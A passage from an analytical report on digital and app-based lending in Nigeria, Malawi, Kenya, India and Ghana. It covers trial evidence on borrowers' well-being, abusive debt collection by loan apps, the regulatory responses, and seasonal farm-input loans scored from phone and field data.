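Between August 2019 and February 2020 the lender put 46,937 new applicants into the trial. It approved half of them regardless of credit score, except in cases of suspected fraud, and the other half only if they scored above its usual threshold. It also randomly set the maximum first loan for each approved applicant, between 1,000 and 13,000 naira (about $3 to $35). Comparing the groups therefore shows the effects of access and of a bigger loan.

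About three months after people signed up, the researchers phoned those who had answered a text invitation and obtained 1,618 usable interviews, around 3% of the people in the trial. Respondents were 30 years old on average. Three quarters were men, a third lived in Lagos and more than a third had a university education. All applicants needed a smartphone and a bank account, so the sample can have included very few smallholders.

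Automatic approval mattered mainly for applicants with low credit scores, whom the lender would otherwise have refused. They borrowed about $30 more from the lender and scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a well-being index that combined life satisfaction and depressive symptoms (a standard deviation measures how much people's results typically vary). Most of the gain came from fewer symptoms of depression. Bigger first offers made no significant difference.

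The researchers found no significant effect on income, spending, savings, financial health, women's economic power or the ability to get through a shock without cutting back, but people approved automatically borrowed less from friends and family. The journal version, *Welfare Effects of Digital Credit* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025), reports the same conclusions.

The well-being effect is surprisingly large. The researchers compare it with that of cash transfers, which give people roughly ten times as much money as the loans and improve mental health by about 0.1 standard deviations on average. They suggest that small sums matter a great deal when people need them, and that people may feel safer knowing they can borrow again. The second idea would explain why bigger offers did not help.

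The result also has less flattering explanations. The comparison group was people the lender had turned down, and a refusal may itself lower someone's mood. Borrowers still owed 46% of the credit they had received when the interviewers called, so the survey reached many of them before they had repaid it. The margin of error is also wide, from about 0.07 to 0.49.

Few people responded. The final sample contained 4.1% of the people in the ordinary-approval group but only 2.8% of those approved automatically. The difference arose largely because the researchers dropped many more respondents without a credit score from the automatic group. They reweighted the data by group and week of enrolment, and the two groups looked alike in age, education and most other respects. But reweighting cannot correct for a difference in mood between those who answered and those who did not. The loans may well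 have made people feel better, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

About 94% of borrowers said they did not regret borrowing, and 86% called the terms fair. But an appendix table lists 68% as "better off without" the lender. This is hard to reconcile with so little regret and may be due to how the interviewers worded the question.

### How a harmed minority can disappear

Björkegren and colleagues write that they can rule out large effects in either direction on the outcomes for which they found no effect. This is fair for some outcomes, but not for household spending. By a rough calculation, the margin of error on that estimate runs from a fall of about 40% to a rise of about 65%. That range includes a cut of a third, which would be a large effect for a family.

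Even a precise average can hide severe harm to a few people. Suppose the Nigerian loans had left the resilience of nine in ten low-scoring applicants unchanged and lowered the tenth's by a full standard deviation, a severe loss. The average would have fallen by 0.1 standard deviations, which is within the resilience index's margin of error of about 0.16 either way, so the researchers would probably have reported no effect. In Malawi, a 12-point rise in satisfaction might likewise mean that 12 people in 100 became satisfied and no one became dissatisfied, or that 20 became satisfied and 8 dissatisfied.

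This pattern has also been found in other kinds of lending. Nielsen, Spaven and colleagues (2026) describe an Egyptian trial in *Opening the Black Box on the Impact of Inclusive Credit*, their review for CGAP of 405 studies of credit to low-income borrowers. The lender offered small businesses loans four times as large as their previous ones. The average effect was negligible, but the strongest performers increased their profits substantially, while the weakest became less profitable and were more likely to close. The lender's usual criteria, such as firm size, were poor at distinguishing the two groups.

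A trial can also look for harm directly by studying people who are already in trouble. In *Helping Borrowers Recover from Loan Default*, Burlando, Kuhn and colleagues studied customers of a digital lender in sub-Saharan Africa whose loans were 90 to 150 days overdue. When the lender offered some of them a plan of four weekly instalments, 25% paid something, compared with 16% of those who got ordinary reminders. Telling people that they could borrow again if they paid did not raise repayment and may have worsened their stress and financial security. A study of average new applicants would not have detected this kind of effect.

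### Time, loan size and the rest of the market

Study length matters especially for digital credit because borrowers can get larger loans over time. In Nigeria the first offer was at most about $35, but the lender's largest loan was 200,000 naira, or $528. At 15%, the lowest monthly rate the researchers observed, a month's interest on that loan would be 30,000 naira, equal to the legal monthly minimum wage. A three-month survey of new customers covers mainly the early, small loans, and the researchers say they cannot draw conclusions about long-term customers.

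Loan size may also explain a conflict between the two studies and the CGAP review. Nielsen and colleagues write that annual rates above 200%, found in some digital credit markets, are harmful whatever the other features of the loan. Kutchova's basic fee comes to about 243% a year and the Nigerian loans cost 195% to 287%, yet neither team found harm on average. But the 10% fee on a loan of 1,000 kwacha is only 14 cents. The annual rate is a poor measure of the burden of one tiny loan, but it matters a great deal if the loan becomes large or the borrower keeps renewing it.

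The loans' benefits may also take time to appear. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that loans helped Kenyan households through shocks, but they had waited at least 18 months. The Nigerian team applied the same measure after three months and found almost no effect, though their margin of error was too wide to rule out one as large as Kenya's.

The best recent evidence on longer borrowing histories comes from more than 139,000 Indonesian credit records, analysed in *The Rise and Regulation of Digital Credit* (Alibhai, Breza and colleagues, 2026). Borrowers whose first loan came from a digital lender defaulted 5 to 7 percentage points more often than those who started with a conventional one. A substantial share of the digital group later moved to cheaper conventional credit, but the gap persisted even after they had moved. Starting with an expensive app loan may damage people's finances or habits,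 or digital lenders may equally be accepting riskier people who would have defaulted more often anyway. The records cannot separate these explanations, but they show that borrowers can run into trouble years after a three-month trial would have ended.

Neither the Malawian nor the Nigerian study measures what phone loans do to a whole market. The Nigerian lender put only 8% of its new applicants into the trial, too few to change how other lenders or relatives behave. If nearly everyone in a district could borrow, moneylenders might lose business or raise their prices, several lenders might compete for the same customers, and a drought might push thousands of people into default in the same month. Nielsen and colleagues add that trials are practical mainly when credit is new to a place, so trials tend to miss the over-indebtedness that builds up once a market is saturated.

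Researchers can measure effects on a market if they randomise places instead of people. *Microfinance Competition in the Presence of Moneylenders* (2026) uses data from a microfinance lender that entered villages at random. Each additional microfinance lender in a village reduced the number of loans households took from moneylenders by 30% to 40%. The microfinance lenders offered conventional loans, and households presumably welcomed the effect. Researchers can rarely study a phone company's loans this way, because the company usually launches a loan across its whole network.

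### What a regulator could conclude

Reviews of the early evidence are consistent with the two studies. Blumenstock, Park and Robinson found no study with a statistically significant negative effect of digital credit. *The Promise and Harms of Digital Credit*, published in 2024 by the research non-profit Innovations for Poverty Action, reached the same conclusion for the average consumer. It noted that the average loan was below $3 in half of the studies, and that surveys and market monitoring had found debt stress, hidden prices and abusive collection. Newer research has not overturned these findings, but it gives more reason to look beyond the average.

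A regulator could reasonably conclude that a single small loan from one lender does not, on average, leave new customers worse off within a few months. That is a good argument against banning such loans outright, since many customers like them and the alternatives can cost more. The Malawian trial also gives reason to doubt that educating borrowers can replace regulation of lenders.

The two studies do not show that the loans are safe for everyone, or that they would stay safe at $500, after five years or alongside six other lenders. Neither study reports results for farmers who are paid once a year, so the findings cannot be extended to them. The consequences of default also differ from country to country. Airtel threatened to report Malawian defaulters to a credit bureau but, as far as the researchers could establish, had not done so by January 2023. In Kenya, lenders had given 3.2 million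 people a negative listing by 2020, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Mobile Instant Credit*. A Malawian study that found little harm from default would therefore not carry over to Kenya.

Regulators can make some decisions without knowing the average harm. A lender that advertises a late fee of 2.5% and charges 12.5% has broken its own terms, and a regulator can establish that from a few loan records. Loan records would also show how many customers repeatedly pay the maximum penalty, how many roll one loan into the next and how quickly their loans grow. Nielsen and colleagues recommend that supervisors track borrowers across successive loans in roughly this way. Tracking would identify borrowers whose difficulties an average does not show, though it would not prove that the loans caused those difficulties.

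## Loan apps that harass borrowers and misuse their data

Loan apps can seriously harm borrowers who pay late, even if they score applicants correctly and charge fees that borrowers understand. Some apps in Kenya, Nigeria and India copied borrowers' contact lists, and in some cases their photographs, to use in collecting debts. When a borrower paid late, collectors called relatives and employers about the debt and threatened to expose the borrower to everyone she knew. All three countries have since banned these methods but have had trouble enforcing the bans against the lenders that use them.

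### Why a contact list works as security

The Center for Financial Inclusion, a research group on finance for low-income people, says app loans are usually $5 to $100. The lender takes no collateral and has no staff who meet the customer. Sending a collector to a village to recover $10 would cost more than the loan, and going to court would cost even more. Airtel in Malawi avoided this problem by deducting late loans from customers' mobile money accounts, but an independent app usually has no such access. It can refuse a defaulter another loan, but that matters little if other apps will lend to her. It can report her to a credit bureau, but that worries only people who expect to need a bank. The main threat a lender can still make from a distance is to damage her reputation.

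The app often gets the data it needs for this when a customer installs it. It asks for permission to read her contacts, messages and files, and she agrees because she will not get the loan otherwise. The software can then send copies to the lender, and deleting the app does not delete them. A collector can later use the contact list that helped to score her to find people to call, and messaging a hundred of them costs almost nothing.

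Harassment can also distort credit scores. The Center for Financial Inclusion argues that these scoring models predict a customer's willingness to repay but not her ability to. A model trained on past repayments also cannot distinguish a customer who paid comfortably from one who paid because a collector threatened to call her mother. If threats raise repayment, the software approves more people like the customer who was threatened.

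A smallholder's contact list may include the shopkeeper who sells to her on credit and the cousin who would lend to her after a bad harvest. If a loan app messages them to say she has defaulted, they could stop helping her, though no official finding covers farmers separately. The poorest are probably less exposed, because an app can copy contacts only from a smartphone and many smallholders borrow by dialing a short code on a basic phone. More of them will be exposed as smartphones get cheaper.

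### What collectors did

In Kenya, Techweez (2021) reported that collectors insulted borrowers and tried to shame them by calling their families. Capital FM (2022) reported that some lenders had contacted defaulters' friends and relatives or threatened defaulters with violence. In *Publication of Regulations for Digital Credit Providers and Commencement of their Supervision* (2022), the Central Bank of Kenya cited high cost, unethical debt collection and the abuse of personal information as reasons for its new rules.

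In April 2023 Kenya's data protection office fined Whitepath, which ran several loan apps, 5 million shillings. Nearly 150 people had complained about the company, many because it had taken their numbers from someone else's phone and contacted them. In September 2023 the office fined Mulla Pride, another app lender, 2.975 million shillings for using contact details it got from third parties to send threatening messages and make threatening calls.

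Nigeria's information technology agency had reached a similar finding in August 2021, when it fined Soko Lending Company, operator of the app Soko Loans, 10 million naira. The company had messaged a borrower's contacts about his debt after his account held too little money to cover a debit. The agency also found that trackers in the app passed data to other firms without telling users. Nigeria's consumer protection commission and other agencies searched the Lagos offices of several lenders in March 2022 after further complaints about harassment.

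India has the largest published counts. The Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, set up a working group in January 2021, shortly after police in Telangana linked several suicides to loan app collectors. That November, the group reported that Indian Android users could download about 1,100 loan apps and that around 600 were illegal. The Reserve Bank's complaints portal received about 2,562 complaints about loan apps between January 2020 and March 2021, most of them about lenders the bank did not regulate. A 2023 BBC investigation counted at least 60 suicides in India among people whom loan app collectors had abused or threatened, some with doctored nude photographs.

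Complaints and fines do not show how common harassment is. Many victims presumably never complain, because they would have to tell an official about their debt, and a press campaign can raise the number of complaints even if lenders' behavior stays the same. The official findings do establish that harassment happened and involved more than a few rogue employees.

### The Kenyan market inquiry

The most detailed official study of a digital credit market comes from Kenya, although it did not measure harassment. The Competition Authority of Kenya opened the inquiry with Innovations for Poverty Action in February 2020, and Putman, Mazer and Blackmon (2021) published the results in *Report on the Competition Authority of Kenya Digital Credit Market Inquiry*. In September and October 2020 they held phone interviews with 793 users of mobile money and similar services, 430 of whom had taken a digital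 loan. They also analysed lenders' records for January 2019 to March 2020. The respondents were richer, younger and more urban than Kenyans in general, and some lenders sent incomplete data or only totals.

In the survey, 77% of borrowers said they had been unable to repay a loan at least once. The pandemic probably raised this figure, since 64% of respondents had lost income, but late payment was also common in records from before the pandemic. At the largest lender for which the researchers could track individual loans, about 19% of loans were late and 7% ended in default. Customers borrowed repeatedly, so the share who had ever paid late or defaulted was much higher, at about two thirds and 36% respectively. Most borrowers in the survey also said they had cut spending on food to repay a loan.

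A third of borrowers in the survey had held several mobile loans at once before the pandemic. The researchers also matched phone numbers across four lenders and found that 6% of customers had accounts with more than one. They treat this as a lower bound because the comparison left out the two largest products. At one app lender, 65% of customers had also borrowed from at least one of the other three.

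Putman and colleagues suspect that people who borrow from several lenders are at greater risk, but their own figures only weakly support this. At the same large lender, 29% of customers who had gone to a rival within 30 days of an earlier loan had defaulted at some point, compared with 36% of all customers. This is probably because people who default find it harder to get new loans, so a long borrowing history is partly a sign that someone has kept paying.

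The researchers calculated what they call an effective annual rate by dividing the fees a customer paid by the amount she borrowed, then scaling the result up to a year based on how many days she kept the money. M-Shwari's 7.5% fee works out to about 91% a year over 30 days, but 391% if the customer repays after a week. The median rate was 96.5% and the mean was 280.5%. Early repayment accounts for much of the gap, so the mean exaggerates the burden, since a customer who repays early pays no more in fees than one who waits.

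One bank automatically extended unpaid loans and charged a new appraisal fee and penalties that its terms did not clearly set out. At the largest lender, borrowers who had never paid a penalty got slightly cheaper credit on their first few loans, but after the seventh loan they paid more than average, even after the researchers adjusted for a general price rise. Only 12% of customers had chosen their lender partly on price, and only 27% knew what any other lender charged.

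Most of the problems respondents reported concerned mobile money, such as phishing or a payment sent to the wrong number. Of those who had a problem, 88% tried to resolve it, and 77% of these said they succeeded. Putman and colleagues concluded that redress was less urgent for digital credit than other issues. The inquiry did not measure abusive debt collection, so that conclusion cannot cover it.

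The inquiry also treated personal data mainly as a competition issue. Safaricom's M-PESA carries the payments of most rival lenders, so the company can see who repays them and could use this to win their best customers. The researchers recommended rules against this. They also wanted lenders to share credit histories and mobile money data on the same day, so that a lender could see an applicant's other debts. This would make loan stacking harder to hide, but it would also give more firms more data about each borrower, and some of those firms had already misused borrowers' data.

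When the inquiry's report came out, non-bank digital lenders were largely unregulated. The central bank had barred them from the credit bureaus in April 2020. This protected their customers from blacklisting, but it took away the lenders' main lawful way to penalise default, apart from refusing another loan. The ban may have made shaming borrowers more attractive, although reports of shaming predate it.

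### What the new rules require

In March 2022 the Central Bank of Kenya (2022) issued regulations that require digital lenders to hold a licence. The regulations do not apply to banks, so they do not cover M-Shwari and KCB M-Pesa. According to Putman and colleagues, products from banks and phone companies made up 97% of digital lending in 2018. The rules therefore cover a small part of the market by volume, but most of the harassment complaints came from that part.

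Before granting a loan, a lender must tell the customer the total cost, the annual rate, the due date and every charge that could apply. It needs the central bank's written approval to launch a product or change how it sets prices. The regulations do not cap the price, but once a loan is overdue, the lender can recover only the principal, interest up to the amount of the principal, and reasonable collection costs. On a 5,000-shilling loan at 15% a month, the interest reaches that limit after about seven months. The limit would protect a borrower from a debt that grows for years, but it would not help a farmer who borrows for seed and repays at harvest five months later.

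The rules on debt collection respond to what the apps had done. Lenders and their agents may not threaten anyone, use obscene language to shame a borrower, post her personal information online or make unsolicited calls to her contacts. They also may not open her contact list to message people about a late payment, but this wording does not clearly ban copying the list. Lenders may collect whatever data they reasonably require for credit appraisal, and a lender could argue that contacts improve its scores. The borrower would then have to trust the lender not to use them for anything else.

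The ban on harassment covers "a customer or any other person", but lenders have to provide a complaints channel only for customers. A borrower's brother who receives threats about the loan must complain to the central bank or the data protection office.

The Reserve Bank of India's digital lending directions of May 2025, which consolidated rules dating from 2022, bar loan apps from reading a phone's contact list, call logs, files or media. Apps may use the camera, microphone or location once, with explicit consent, to sign up a customer and check her identity. They may collect other data only if they need it and she has consented beforehand, and she can withdraw that consent. The lender must pay the loan directly into her bank account and give her a fact sheet with the full annual cost, and it cannot charge her for the services of the company that runs the app. She has at least one day to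 cancel by returning the principal with interest for the time she held it. If she defaults, the lender must tell her the name of any recovery agent before the agent contacts her. Separate instructions from 2022 forbid agents to humiliate borrowers publicly, intrude on their family and friends, or call before 8 a.m. or after 7 p.m.

Nigeria's consumer protection commission brought its consumer lending regulations into force in July 2025, replacing an interim framework from 2022. Lenders, including those that advance airtime, must register with the commission, state their terms clearly and follow the national data protection law. They may not issue unsolicited loans, a practice that had let apps send people money and then demand repayment. A lender that breaks the rules faces a fine of up to 100 million naira or 1% of its turnover, and the commission can bar its directors for up to five years.

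Since May 2023, Google has barred personal loan apps in its store from reading users' contacts and photographs. The rule applies in all three countries. It is stricter than Kenya's regulations, but it does not protect a borrower who installs an app from a link in a text message.

None of these rules depends on whether the lender uses AI. A threatening message is illegal whether a language model or a person sends it, and nobody has to work out how the lender's software operates before acting on a complaint. This may be an advantage over laws that classify AI systems by their declared use, since harassment happens after the software has scored the borrower, and the European Union has so far monitored AI in debt collection without listing it as high-risk. Harassment also predates the apps. Finance in Africa reports that customers of Kenyan microfinance companies complained of abuse after defaulting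 for a single day, and a law that Parliament passed in 2024 bans those companies from harassing borrowers and their guarantors.

### What licensing did not stop

By October 2026 the central bank had licensed 281 lenders, according to Capital FM's *CBK licenses 29 more digital lenders, taking total to 281* (2026). They had made 9.6 million loans worth 165.1 billion shillings by August. The central bank had received more than 900 applications since March 2022, so over 600 had not led to a licence, partly because many applicants had yet to submit the documents it had asked for.

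A lender in that position did not necessarily have to stop lending. The regulations let firms already operating in 2022 keep lending while the central bank considered their applications, provided they followed the rules. The central bank has to decide within 60 days of an application being complete, so a lender that never completed its application could in principle operate for years without a licence. The central bank can refuse such a lender a licence, but there is no licence for it to revoke.

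The available fines are also small. The central bank can fine a lender up to 500,000 shillings for each violation, plus 10,000 for every day the violation continues. The licensed lenders' average loan is about 17,200 shillings, so the maximum basic fine equals roughly 29 average loans. The data protection office fined Whitepath ten times that amount. A firm that harasses thousands of people could face many separate fines. It could also lose its licence, which is probably the more serious threat to a lender with a valuable business.

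The Central Bank of Kenya's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (May 2026) acknowledges that "many challenges" continued to limit the effectiveness of the 2022 rules, including confusion over which lenders they covered. The Standard reported in *Will new law end consumer exploitation by 'shylocks'?* that the central bank had found five dominant lenders for vehicles, motorcycles and other assets operating without authorisation. In December 2024, Parliament extended the licensing requirement to every non-bank lender that takes no deposits, including those that lend offline. EY (2025) lists buy-now-pay-later firms, peer-to-peer lenders and asset financiers among the businesses that the change brought under the requirement.

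The central bank has also drafted replacement regulations with an enforceable code of conduct and stricter reporting. The draft would let it drop an application if the lender ignores a request for information for three months, which would limit how long an incomplete application could protect a lender (Central Bank of Kenya, 2025). Firms with less than 20 million shillings in capital would need only to register, and the central bank would not normally vet their managers. This spares small lenders a heavy burden, but a tiny firm can still run an abusive app. The new regulations were still awaiting publication in May 2026. The central bank's assessment of their costs and benefits is not very convincing, because it discusses the effect on banks, which the regulations exempt, and concludes that they "will not impact the Public". It contains no figures on complaints, so it does not show whether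 harassment has fallen since 2022.

Apps that never apply for a licence are harder to regulate. In July 2026 Kenya's central bank was still asking the public to report them (Kamau, 2026, *CBK Urges Kenyans to Report Illegal Loan Apps*). India has the same problem on a larger scale. Its finance ministry told parliament that Google had removed more than 2,500 loan apps from its store between April 2021 and July 2022, and about 2,200 more in the year to August 2023. An operator can bring a banned app back under a new name within days. Since July 2025 the Reserve Bank has published a list of the apps that regulated lenders use, so borrowers can check an app before installing it. But the bank's directions bind only the lenders it regulates and their partners, and most of the complaints its working group counted were about firms outside its authority. In December 2024 the finance ministry published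 a draft law that would make unregulated lending a crime, with prison terms for lenders who harass borrowers.

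## Farm-input loans scored from phone and satellite data

Several African lenders now time their loans to the farming season. They supply seed and fertiliser instead of cash, add insurance and planting advice, and collect most of the money after harvest. In a Kenyan trial, one such package raised maize farmers' profits by 16% to 18%, but that lender admitted farmers without scoring them. The evidence on loans from digital lenders is weaker. A trial in Ghana found no average gain in profit, and in a Nigerian study only 38% of borrowers had repaid in full more than a year after repayments began. These packages also carry a risk that cash loans do not, because the same firm advises the farmer on what to plant and lends her the seed and fertiliser.

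### From sign-up to harvest

Apollo Agriculture, which started in 2016 and lends in Kenya and Zambia, has fully automated its lending decisions. GSMA's *AI-driven smallholder farmer lending in Africa* describes the procedure. A field officer visits the farmer and enters her plot size, crops, household details and farming habits into an app, and Apollo's staff check the entries. Software combines the entries with satellite images and any credit bureau record to estimate how likely she is to repay. It approves or refuses the loan while the officer is still at the farm, and it offers lower rates to farmers it scores as safer. Before Apollo automated this step, applicants waited two or three days.

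The satellite images probably play a limited role in the score. The free ones are too coarse for plots under two acres, which make up most of Apollo's business, and sharper ones would cost too much for loans that average less than $150. The score must therefore depend heavily on what field officers type in. Some officers have entered false information, so Apollo's software monitors how and when they use their phones.

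Apollo lends to some farmers it considers risky to find out whether they repay. This gives it repayment data that most lenders lack, but a farmer who defaults on one of these loans still owes the money. Apollo also learns slowly, because a loan takes a season of four to eight months to produce a result, and a drought or a fall in prices can make a good model look bad.

An approved farmer gets a voucher on her phone and exchanges it for seed and fertiliser at an agro-dealer's shop. Apollo's maize loans are usually 15,000 to 24,000 shillings (about $115 to $180), enough for up to a hectare, and run for eight months with a large final payment after harvest. *Impact of Integrating Digitalization and Financialisation in Agriculture Among Smallholder Farmers* (Obala, 2024) reports that the farmer also pays a 10% deposit and a monthly fee of 2% of the loan. The loan comes with crop insurance and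 advice on growing the crop.

DigiFarm, Safaricom's farming service, draws more on phone data. Under Safaricom's *Terms and Conditions for DigiFarm Loan* (2021), the farmer lets DigiFarm collect her mobile money records, government identity records and farm details, and photograph her land with any technology it chooses. DigiFarm and a partner bank develop the credit score, and DigiFarm can refuse her a loan without giving a reason. Safaricom's product page for one partner, *Sidian Bank*, lists a deposit of 17.5% and a term of 180 days for maize. If the farmer sells through a buyer on the platform, DigiFarm can deduct the loan from the buyer's payment before she receives it, according to Safaricom's *DigiFarm Sidian Bank Product*.

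One Acre Fund, a non-profit that has worked in Kenya since 2006, uses digital tools mainly to register farmers and collect payments. Its staff sign up farmers on tablets, and by 2016 all 198,000 of its Kenyan clients could repay by phone, according to the Better Than Cash Alliance, which promotes digital payments. Farmers no longer had to wait for an officer to collect cash each week. They borrow in groups whose members are jointly responsible for their loans. The organisation sends planting reminders by text message, but most of its training takes place in person. Text messages alone seem to bring modest benefits at a very low cost, according to AgriFocus Africa's *Harnessing the benefits of digital agriculture for smallholder farmers in East Africa*, which covers six text-message programmes that reached over 128,000 farmers in Kenya and Rwanda.

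### What a mismatch in timing costs

Suppose a farmer borrows 10,000 shillings for seed and fertiliser and will sell her maize five months later. A phone lender charges an illustrative fee of 7.5% every 30 days and keeps renewing the loan until harvest, though many phone lenders would not let it run that long. If she pays each fee as it falls due, she pays 3,750 shillings in total, most of it from money other than her crop income. If the lender adds each unpaid fee to the debt, she owes 14,356 shillings at harvest, of which 4,356 is fees.

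A single seasonal loan would cost much less at some farm lenders' rates. The Nigerian lender Crop2Cash charged 30,000 naira on inputs worth 200,000, or 15% for the season, which would be 1,500 shillings on the same loan. Farmerline, the lender in the Ghanaian trial, charged 4% a month, or about 2,000 shillings over five months if the farmer repaid everything at the end.

The stated rate may leave out part of the price. According to Tech-ish's *Apollo Agriculture and Kaleidofin Close Kenya’s First Private-Sector Agri Securitisation* (2026), Apollo's farmers receive inputs with the interest built into the price, and the companies have not published the terms. If a 10,000-shilling voucher bought goods that cost 8,500 in cash elsewhere, the farmer would be charged 1,500 shillings extra before the first monthly fee. Five fees of 2% would bring the total to 2,500, or 29% of the goods' cash price.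 That would still be cheaper than renewing the phone loan, but she would have to compare shop prices to work out the full cost.

Payments on seasonal loans also fall due at awkward times. A 17.5% deposit on a 10,000-shilling loan is 1,750 shillings, which a farmer has to pay at planting, when farmers tend to be shortest of cash. One Acre Fund's groups must finish repaying within two weeks of the harvest, when many farmers are selling and prices are low. If she misses DigiFarm's deadline, the 2021 terms add a default charge equal to the original fee plus 10% of the outstanding loan. On a 10,000-shilling loan with a 1,500-shilling fee, she would owe at least 2,500 shillings more.

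### What independent studies found

A project at the University of California, Davis, set out to study this kind of loan in Kenya. MRR Innovation Lab's *Assessing the Impact of Digital Loans for Agriculture in Kenya* explains that ordinary digital loans are often too small to pay for a real investment and too short to cover a crop cycle. The researchers planned a larger digital loan that farmers would repay after harvest, with insurance against bad weather, and wanted to measure its effects on income, food security and mental health. The project, which had a budget of $31,626 for 2020 to 2024, was a feasibility study meant to prepare for a trial, so it does not show whether such loans help Kenyan farmers.

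The closest test so far took place in Ghana. *Access to Digital Credit for Smallholder Farmers* (Karlan, Lambon-Quayefio and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with Farmerline, which scores farmers on their farm's characteristics, past production and crop sales. Its software accepted 62% of applicants. The researchers then chose at random which of 1,372 accepted farmers, most of them growing cocoa, would be offered fertiliser and pesticide on credit, worth up to about $75. Repayments began after three months. Because the trial included only accepted farmers, it measured the effect of credit on them but not how well the software selected borrowers.

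Farmers offered the loans spent 11% more on inputs, though the margin of error just includes zero. They did not produce or sell significantly more, and the researchers could rule out an average profit gain above 15%. Only 59% of farmers offered a loan received one, and 17% of the comparison group got one by mistake, which would make any real effect look smaller. Farmerline had promised delivery within 30 days, but just over a quarter of borrowers got their inputs in that time. The rest got theirs too late to apply them at the best time, and still had to pay.

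Farmers who got their inputs on time produced and sold more than the comparison group, by over 29% of the average level before the trial. VoxDev's *Can digital credit unlock investment in smallholder farms?* (2026) describes late delivery as the main reason profits did not rise. That is plausible, but the researchers did not randomise who got inputs on time. Some of these farmers lived near the Farmerline agent and heard when the truck was coming, and they may have been more energetic farmers anyway.

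*Credit Access, Demand, and Repayment among Smallholder Farmers in Nigeria* (Ambler, Balana and colleagues, 2025) followed 286 farmers in Kaduna state who had received inputs on credit from Crop2Cash. More than a year after repayments began, 38% had repaid in full and 27% had paid nothing. Crop2Cash had told the researchers that 80% to 90% of borrowers usually paid on time. Repayments picked up again after the next rainy season, when the company was still pursuing the debts. Some late payers had probably been short of cash rather than unwilling to pay.

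Farmers who had cleared their debts had more land (1.42 hectares on average, compared with 0.95), better soil and higher crop sales than those who had paid nothing. Ambler and colleagues suggest that lenders use such information to choose borrowers. This would probably reduce defaults, but by turning away the farmers with the least land.

The best results come from One Acre Fund. *Can Smallholder Extension Transform African Agriculture?* (Deutschmann, Duru and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial in Teso, western Kenya, in 2017. Farmers paid a deposit of about $5 and formed groups, then a public lottery decided which groups could join that year. Staff weighed maize from two randomly placed squares in each farmer's field and measured the land by GPS. Participants produced 26% more maize and earned 16% more profit. The journal version, *Relaxing multiple agricultural productivity constraints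 at scale* (Deutschmann, Duru and colleagues, 2025), reports gains of 24% and 18%.

One Acre Fund's own staff collected the data, and one of the researchers worked for it. But an outside firm audited the data collection and two independent researchers did the analysis, so the result is fairly credible. It provides little evidence about scoring, though, because any farmer with a phone number, a national identity card and a quarter of an acre to plant with maize could apply, and the size of the loan depended on how much land she enrolled.

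J-PAL's *Can relaxing credit constraints boost farmers' profits?*, a review of 23 randomised trials, also finds that packages do better than credit alone. Only two of the ten credit or grant studies that measured profits found an increase, but three of the four packages that combined credit or grants with other services raised income or profits. One of those four was tested in the One Acre Fund trial, so the review's support for that trial is only partly independent.

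The lenders' own figures are more favourable. GSMA reports that Apollo's customers get yields 2 to 2.5 times Kenya's national average. That average includes farmers who cannot afford fertiliser or whom Apollo would have refused, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from the loans. CGIAR, an agricultural research partnership, lists nearly 60,000 DigiFarm input loans with repayment of almost 90%, a figure from the programme itself. Deutschmann and colleagues cite repayment above 97% at One Acre Fund. These repayment rates do not show how many farmers sold livestock or skipped meals to repay.

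### Farmers' experience in Ugenya

In 2024, Obala interviewed farmers in Ugenya, a rural district near Lake Victoria, who were registered with Apollo or One Acre Fund. She interviewed 15 individually and ten as a group. An Apollo agent helped her find them, and she did not check their accounts against the lenders' records, so her findings show what can go wrong but not how often.

One young woman with an acre of land, two cows and three goats answered all of Apollo's questions. She said Apollo refused her a loan because she had once defaulted on a 500-shilling loan (about $4) from another app. Defaulting on a small consumer loan can therefore prevent a farmer from financing a season's crop.

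Apollo's customers complained most about insurance. They had paid for cover but said they received nothing when drought ruined their crops. A man who had joined both schemes left One Acre Fund for the same reason. A woman who had fallen behind on repayments to One Acre Fund said she got daily calls and messages before the group's facilitator came and took her harvest. Obala's grandmother said a neighbour had lost a goat in the same way. Farmers also struggled to read messages in English, and one relied on her grandchildren to translate them.

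Farmers also had reasons to stay. They valued getting seed and fertiliser on time, and they could sell their surplus to whomever they liked. One man belonged to five platforms, choosing each for the crops it served best. Obala sees belonging to several platforms as a source of bargaining power for farmers. But if the man borrowed from several of them, his loans would all fall due after the same harvest.

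### When the lender is also the adviser

Safaricom advertises DigiFarm as a single place where farmers can get discounted inputs, loans, lessons and insurance, and find buyers. A firm that sells fertiliser on credit earns more when it recommends more fertiliser. Apollo's investors include Yara Growth Ventures, an arm of one of the world's largest fertiliser makers. But a lender loses money when its customers' crops fail, so it has a reason to advise them well that an ordinary shopkeeper does not have.

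That reason gets weaker if the lender passes on the risk. In 2026 Apollo sold loans worth 370 million shillings, owed by 23,839 farmers, to investors for 276 million. According to Tech-ish, Apollo gets its cash at once and the investors are paid as the farmers repay. Apollo can then lend to more farmers, but unless it keeps part of the risk, a failed harvest costs it less than before. None of the studies tested whether these lenders recommend more inputs than farmers need. In Nigeria, though, the main reason farmers gave for turning down extra inputs on credit was that they did not need the ones on offer.

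Credit also makes bad advice more expensive. Suppose a farmer would normally spend 3,000 shillings of her savings on fertiliser, but a lender's adviser recommends a 15,000-shilling package and the fertiliser turns out to be wrong for her soil. Without the loan, she would have lost at most her 3,000 shillings and part of her crop. With it, she loses part of her crop and owes 15,000 shillings plus fees. If the lender reports her to a credit bureau, she may also be unable to finance the next season. The lender can still demand repayment even though its own adviser recommended the package, and the 2021 DigiFarm terms do not cancel the debt if the advice or the seed was bad.

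A Tanzanian trial in J-PAL's review shows how this could happen without anyone cheating the farmer. Maize farmers who received only a voucher bought more fertiliser, but the fertiliser corrected just one of their soil's deficiencies, and their yields did not rise. Only those who also got advice based on a soil test harvested more. The vouchers were grants, so the farmers lost little, but with a loan they would have owed money for fertiliser that had not helped.

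Even when farmers get good advice, a drought can leave a whole district unable to repay. Group liability works when one member has a bad year. In a group of ten who owe 15,000 shillings each, the other nine can cover her debt for about 1,700 shillings apiece. If drought ruins six of them, the remaining four would each owe another 22,500 shillings on top of their own loans. J-PAL notes that this is why neighbours make poor guarantors for each other. Lenders could then blacklist most of a village in the same month, and its farmers would have trouble borrowing for seed when they most needed it.

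### The case for bundling

Defenders of bundles argue that bundling addresses these dangers. Deutschmann and colleagues point out that shops in the region often sell poor-quality seed and fertiliser. A lender that vets its suppliers may therefore protect farmers even as it limits their choice. Training makes borrowed fertiliser less likely to go to waste. Insurance is meant to cover drought losses, which group members cannot cover for each other, and the MRR Innovation Lab expects it to reduce the risk of default for both lender and borrower. One Acre Fund also cancels part of the loan if the crop fails.

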